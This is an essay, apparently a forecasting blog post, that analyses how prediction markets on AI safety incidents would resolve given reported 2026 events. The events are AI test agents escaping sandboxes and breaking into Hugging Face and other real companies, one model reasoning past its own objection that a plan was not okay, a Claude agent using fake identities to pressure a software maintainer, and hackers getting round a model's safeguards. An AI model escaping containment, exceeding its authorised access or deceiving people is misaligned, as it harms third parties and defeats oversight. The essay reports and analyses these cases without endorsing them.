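ProjectVictory wrote the list in response to a much looser Manifold market by HenriThunberg, *10. The first real AI safety incident will occur*. That market takes its question from predictions for 2025 by Rob Toews, a partner at the investment firm Radical Ventures, and resolves however Toews later decides. Its probability was 48% in April 2025, with 14 traders, and 40% in October, with 18. ProjectVictory would have bet it down to 20% if the criteria had been stricter and Toews hadn't been judging his own prediction.

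In *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions*, Toews (2025) judged five of the ten predictions wrong, including this one, which means the market resolves NO under Thunberg's rule. The closest case was a cyberattack reported by Anthropic, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group got round the safeguards on its model Claude and set it to hack into organisations autonomously. Toews didn't count it because the hackers had chosen the goals and directed the high-level actions. For Toews, a real safety incident doesn't have to hurt anyone, but the AI must act on its own goals against its users' intentions, for example by secretly copying itself to another server.

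Other creators draw the line between agent and tool elsewhere. Suppose a hacker orders an attack and leaves an AI to plan and run it:

| Market | What makes the AI responsible | Would the attack count? |
|---|---|---|
| Eterevsky | It leads the attack, which people couldn't have managed without it | Yes, with $1 billion of damage |
| ScroogeMcDuck | It acts maliciously or recklessly, without orders from an authorised person | Probably, if enough people die |
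| ProjectVictory (misaligned agents) | It intentionally pursues goals that its user or developers didn't intend | Probably not |
| Thunberg | Toews judges that it acted on its own goals | No |

Toews's line is the most useful for judging whether AI systems are slipping out of human control, which is also the subject of the $100 million loss-of-control market for 2026. It leaves out too much to show how much damage to expect, since the victims of an attack suffer the same losses whoever chose the target.

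A market on pure misuse can be just as restrictive if it requires a long enough chain of events. Manifold's *Will a deepfake impersonating a White House official* would resolve YES if such a fake led to a military incident involving American troops by 7 October 2025. Someone had to make and distribute the fake, it had to contribute directly to hostilities or a significant military response, and credible sources had to confirm the connection. The market had 40 traders and resolved NO on 18 October, after one of them asked the creator to resolve it. The result is weak evidence of how often people use deepfakes to impersonate officials, because the market would also have resolved NO if a fake had fooled thousands of people without leading to a military incident.

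### A thousand deaths, one car at a time

Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* had six traders and stood at 73% in February 2026. For the market to resolve YES, an official report or a major news organisation must identify an AI system as a primary cause of the deaths, in one incident or "a clearly linked chain of incidents". In December 2025 a trader asked whether occasional deaths caused by a large fleet of self-driving cars would count once they passed 1,000, even if the cars were safer than human drivers. The creator said yes, but doubted that self-driving cars would kill many people.

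The ruling makes a large difference because nearly 40,000 people a year die on American roads. If self-driving cars took over a quarter of the driving and were ten times as safe as human drivers, about 1,000 people a year would still die in crashes involving them. If investigators blamed the AI for enough of those deaths, the market could resolve YES because of a technology that had saved thousands of lives. Deaths from AI weapons could also lead to a YES. One trader bought Ṁ100 of YES and linked to an article about AI weapons in Ukraine, whereas ProjectVictory's list excludes a weapon that kills its intended target.

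*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives much lower numbers. It reports forecasts from May and June 2026 for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median AI expert gave it 62%, the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) 70%, and the general public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives a rough probability of 31% to 35% by then, which is less than half the market's price for an event with twenty times as many deaths.

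Part of the gap arises because the survey is about a single event, while the market counts crashes over several years. The survey's forecasters most often expected errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or cyberattacks, and less often expected transport accidents. But the market's price also comes from just six people and Ṁ904 of trading, so the survey deserves more weight where the two conflict.

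The gap persists for the largest disasters. Experts put the chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity by 2050 at 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. ScroogeMcDuck's market on a billion deaths, about 12% of humanity, stood at 7% with a deadline ten years earlier. Traders would have trouble collecting on a YES, which should have lowered the price, so thin trading probably explains the high price better than special knowledge does.

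## 2026: real incidents meet the wordings

### Prices before the summer

According to Manifold, the market on a $100 million loss-of-control incident in 2026 rose from 22% in April that year to 25% in May. If traders' view of the risk had stayed the same, the price should have fallen to about 20% because less of the year remained. Instead, three more people traded, and roughly Ṁ100 of new bets pushed it up.

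The market's AI-written rules define loss of control broadly but require a large financial loss. An AI is out of control if it acts in ways its developers didn't intend, evades human oversight or "behaves autonomously in harmful ways". The damage has to be quantifiable, directly attributable to the AI and publicly documented by 31 December. Misuse by people and harm from a system working as designed don't count. The background text cites a survey by the accounting firm EY in which AI incidents cost companies an average of over $4.4 million each, so a typical incident would cause only about a twentieth of the required damage.

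Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* covers companies harmed by their own AI agents. It was at 21% in April, with seven traders. The company must be worth more than $10 billion, and its own staff must have started the agent without meaning any harm. The damage must exceed $1 billion, bankrupt the company or halve its market value. A commenter asked how the market would resolve if Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, introduced a billion-dollar bug. The creator then added a rule that the agent itself must take the harmful action, so a bug that a person approves and releases doesn't count.

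In April the company market was priced only one point below the $100 million loss-of-control market. It should have been priced far lower. Nearly any accident that satisfied the company market would also be a $100 million loss of control, but many $100 million incidents would cause less than $1 billion in damage or hit someone other than the company running the agent.

Manifold's *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data* has a much longer deadline, the end of 2045. It went from 61% with three traders in December 2025 to 60% with five in February 2026. Over twenty years, 60% implies a chance of only about 4.5% a year.

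### Three hurdles and a trading bot

Traders gave a higher probability to the theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which a thief could use to run it. Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of* stood at 41% in May 2026, with 36 traders. It resolves YES if Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses a cyberattack before 2027 and believes the attackers stole the weights of one of its proprietary models.

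A trading bot made the best case against that price. Several AI systems bet on Manifold, where a robot icon marks their comments, and the writers of one comment introduced themselves as "three Claude Opus 4.6 agents". The bot on the weights market bought Ṁ62 of NO at about 54%, arguing that YES faced a "triple hurdle". Someone has to break into a leading lab and steal from it, the stolen material has to include the weights rather than just code or data, and the lab has to announce the theft despite a strong incentive to play breaches down. The bot estimated a 25% chance. For a price of 41% to be right, each step would need a 74% chance given the one before, assuming all three are equally likely.

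A later comment, apparently from the same bot, lowered the estimate to 18% and reported betting another Ṁ78 on NO. It reviewed the near misses. Anthropic had disclosed unauthorised access to a preview of its model Claude Mythos in April, but had said that nobody stole the weights. Labs had also complained about distillation, in which a rival trains a model on another model's answers, but this copies the model's behaviour without taking its weights. The closest precedent was a 2023 breach of an internal forum at OpenAI, which became public only in 2024. With a similar delay, a theft in 2026 would become public after the market's deadline.

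The argument is good and unusually easy to check, but it barely affected the price. The Ṁ78 bet moved the market from 43.3% to 39.6%, and by the time of the May copy it was back at 41%. A trader who believed the probability was 18% would have good reason to keep buying, but the bot's whole position was Ṁ140. It also isn't always obvious whether a human or an AI wrote a comment. On the company-damage market, a user had to ask a bot called Terminator2 which of the two had written its previous message.

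### What happened in July

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The models were taking a test of hacking ability, with some of their usual safeguards loosened, when they escaped an environment OpenAI had meant to be isolated. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it five days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, estimated in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) that the intrusion involved about 17,600 actions over four and a half days.

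According to early accounts, the agents were trying to get the test's hidden answers. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Neither account suggests that they meant to damage Hugging Face.

The disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) lists Meta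 among the companies whose models reached outside systems during tests. Simon Willison (2026) wrote on his blog that Google had confirmed break-ins by its Gemini model at three companies.

The latest public copies of the market pages predate all this, so later prices and resolutions are unknown, including for Gao's warning-shot market, whose deadline passed on 20 October. The wordings still allow a fairly confident guess in most cases:

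| Market | Last known price | Does the Hugging Face breach count? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access (mirrored) | 88%, April 2025 | Very probably | OpenAI had asked for hacking of some kind |
| Rogue AI incident (vluzko) | 89%, July 2025 | Probably | Harmful goal, or just unexpected skill? |
| Restricted high-risk systems | 60%, February 2026 | Probably not | The type of target, and the need for an official finding |
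| $100 million loss of control | 25%, May 2026 | Probably not | Limited damage |
| Damage to a major company | 21%, April 2026 | No | Hugging Face didn't start the agents |
| Stolen weights | 41%, May 2026 | Not without a further disclosure | A lab must report stolen weights |
| Warning shot (Gao) | 18%, December 2025 | Probably not | No clear second lab |

### When a test reaches a real company

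The mirrored question requires a report that an AI has "independently" gained unauthorised access to another computer system. According to its background, actions that the AI's creators might not have predicted are of particular interest. Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, called the breach the first cyberattack that an AI had conceived, designed and executed. But Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity, said in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* that the agent "was asked to do something, and it did it".

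Both descriptions are fair, but they concern different decisions. OpenAI asked for hacking, but nobody there picked Hugging Face as a target. The question contrasts independence with human guidance, and a person who sets a test isn't guiding an attack on a company outside that test, so YES is the better reading. The Manifold market still has to wait for Metaculus to agree. Anthropic's cases are weaker because the models were told to break into a target and mostly mistook real systems for part of the exercise.

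Metaculus forecasters hadn't expected this so soon. In July 2025, *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) had a median date of July 2028 for an AI getting into systems outside its designated environment, and its 14 forecasters put only a quarter of the probability before 30 January 2027. The expectations of Manifold's traders are less clear, because their markets implied different rates. A version of Manifold's unauthorised-access market with a deadline at the start of 2026 was still at 23% in November 2025. With at most two months left, that implied a chance of at least 12% a month, several times the rate in the market that runs to 2033.

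The market on restricted high-risk systems is much harder to satisfy. It requires a "deployed" AI, meaning one in use in the real world and not just in a laboratory demonstration. IST argues that the summer's incidents appeared in deployment as well as in testing, but this may not show that the AI itself was deployed. IST's scale gives weight to incidents that spread from a test environment to a production environment, meaning systems in everyday use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face's production systems were being tested at the time, and one of the two OpenAI models involved hadn't been released.

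The type of target supports a NO resolution. The rules cover systems whose misuse could cause serious harm, such as power grids, files for making dangerous pathogens, or secret stores of severe hacking tools. Hugging Face's internal data doesn't obviously qualify, though one could argue about whether the answers to a hacking test do. The market also excludes tests on fake or simulated systems, but that exclusion doesn't apply because Hugging Face is real.

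A government or international body must also describe the event as a serious breach, or news coverage must cite one that does. A careful creator should reject the "disruption of critical infrastructure" classification in OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*. It looks like what a YES holder needs, but an AI generated it, and the page carries a warning not to treat it as the official view of the OECD or its members.

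### Whether the agents went rogue

OpenAI's agents went further than the student's sandbox-breaking AI, which vluzko's rules exclude, because they attacked another company after getting out. A NO bettor could still compare the two, since the agents were taking a hacking test.

Marius Hobbhahn, the head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" fits if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it means the model developed malicious goals. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* rejects the idea that an AI can't be misaligned if it is only following instructions. In the best-known thought experiment about misalignment, an AI follows an instruction to make paperclips and destroys the world to make more of them. The post also reports a stricter definition from Samuel Hammond, who reserves "rogue AI" for a system that has escaped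 its servers and is acting to evade human control. The July incident doesn't meet that definition. vluzko's rules require only an attempt at significant harm by an AI that nobody trained to cause it.

The evidence about motive also changed over the summer. On 30 July Anthropic described its three cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. One model had stopped once it realised that its target was real. Another had noted in its reasoning that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that everything was staged. By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task as alignment problems. A creator who resolved a market in the first week of August would have relied on the earlier, milder account.

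The later post also covered a test by the UK's AI Security Institute that is stronger evidence for YES than Anthropic's original three. According to IST, a Claude agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. The institute had allowed the agent internet access, but nobody had asked it to deceive anyone. Even if vluzko rejected the Hugging Face breach because of the sandbox exclusion, this attempt would be hard to dismiss.

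### Damage without a price

IST placed the summer's incidents at Level 2 on a scale that runs from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, a fundamental breakdown of control. That supports the first half of the $100 million market's wording, but the known facts do not meet the second half. In a public statement carried by Scientific American, Hugging Face said the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, with no sign of tampering with its public models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes replacing credentials, tightening defences and working with outside forensic specialists. The cost of this work seems unlikely to reach $100 million.

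OpenAI's own losses could be larger, since it paused some training projects afterwards, but it chose to pause, and the rules require damage that comes directly from the AI's uncontrolled behaviour. Counting the cost of precautions could also have the odd effect of making YES more likely when a company responds responsibly than when it carries on as before.

The company-damage market doesn't cover the incident for a different reason. It only counts damage to a company from agents that its own insiders started. Hugging Face's insiders didn't start these agents. OpenAI's did, so OpenAI itself would have to suffer $1 billion of damage for the incident to count.

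The remaining uncertainty about stolen weights is whether the agents also took any of OpenAI's. In September 2026, the 14 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July* gave a 7% chance of confirmation that the agents had copied any OpenAI model weights out of the company. Manifold's rules don't require the thief to be human, so its market could arguably resolve YES if OpenAI announced that its own agents had stolen the weights.

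### Gao's second lab

IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes OpenAI as treating the incident as a "warning shot", which is Gao's own phrase. OpenAI also promised better containment and monitoring, and said it would pause some training while it put them in place. Under Gao's rules, a public statement of this kind counts if it comes with a shift in priorities. OpenAI probably meets the rules as written, though a strict judge might object that most of the promised work is security, while Gao asks for substantially more effort on alignment.

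Some evidence points the other way. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman was in Washington in the week after the disclosure, pushing for a quick release of the company's latest model. OpenAI did later pause work on Astra, a different model from the one that breached Hugging Face. But a report linked in ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* attributes the pause to Astra crossing a "critical threshold" in hacking ability, rather than to the breach.

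Gao's other route, through published work, requires an event that people broadly accept as a warning shot. The Axios headline is some evidence of that acceptance, though it mainly warns people who defend computer systems. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the hack was new and that the interesting question is why people took it seriously. Acceptance alone is not enough for Gao's market, because at least one more listed lab also had to change course by 20 October, or at least two more under the "more than 2" sentence.

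Anthropic has the best claim to have done so. It stopped external hacking tests of unreleased models, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and built monitors that can halt a run. OpenAI's disclosure had directly prompted the review that led to these steps. But Anthropic isn't on Gao's list. Some of its largest changes also came too early to be a reaction, including a month-long freeze in April on changes to its training environments and the reassignment of about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

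Google, DeepMind and Meta are on the list and disclosed incidents, but disclosure doesn't show that they changed direction. The evidence is also weak for the other two listed labs, Microsoft and BAAI. Microsoft drafted a code of conduct in September, but a draft doesn't show that the company had sharply changed direction, or that the breach was the reason. BAAI wasn't among the labs that reported incidents.

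NO therefore looks like the right resolution, with some room for disagreement. Gao wanted a single event with a simultaneous response, but the summer brought a series of incidents with responses spread over months. Political reactions don't help the case for YES, because Gao's market counts only what AI developers do. That excludes the two bills in Congress that Astral Codex Ten points to, one requiring AI companies to publish safety cases and undergo audits, the other requiring them to be able to switch their AIs off quickly. Astral Codex Ten also says it may be too soon to credit the breach for the good news from Washington.

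### Three days of headlines

Manifold's *When will an AI-related event dominate the mainstream news cycle* resolves to the first year in which a story about AI leads at least two major outlets for three consecutive days, so it doesn't depend on who changed course. The story has to concern what an AI can do, what it did or what followed, so hearings, new laws and product launches don't count. In April 2026 its 17 traders put 21% on 2026 and 40% on 2027.

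The Hugging Face breach fits the market's subject, but its timing fits less well because the disclosures came in instalments and much of the follow-up was political. IST mentions letters to the White House and Congress, a House subcommittee's request for a briefing, and an instruction from state attorneys general that OpenAI preserve its records. To resolve the market on this story, the creator would have to check front pages day by day and decide what "lead story" means on a website that changes every hour. The market could also resolve YES on good news, such as an AI solving a famous mathematical problem or an AI-written novel winning a major prize.

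### Separate markets for each lab

Samuel Albanie, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has called for outsiders to run separate markets on incidents at each lab. Anthropic's response happens not to count under Gao's rules, and separate markets would at least fix that. Outside judges would also help, since a lab has an interest in whether people call its accident an operational failure or an alignment failure.

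Finding out what happened is the harder problem. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its own systems, but the organisations that Claude entered learned about it from Anthropic, which had searched 141,006 test runs. In a market on each lab's incidents, a company that searched its records and published the results would look more dangerous than one that never checked. Outsiders could correct for this only if they could inspect the records. Anthropic said it was discussing such a review with METR, including access to all the transcripts, and markets on each lab would need a similar review of every company they covered.
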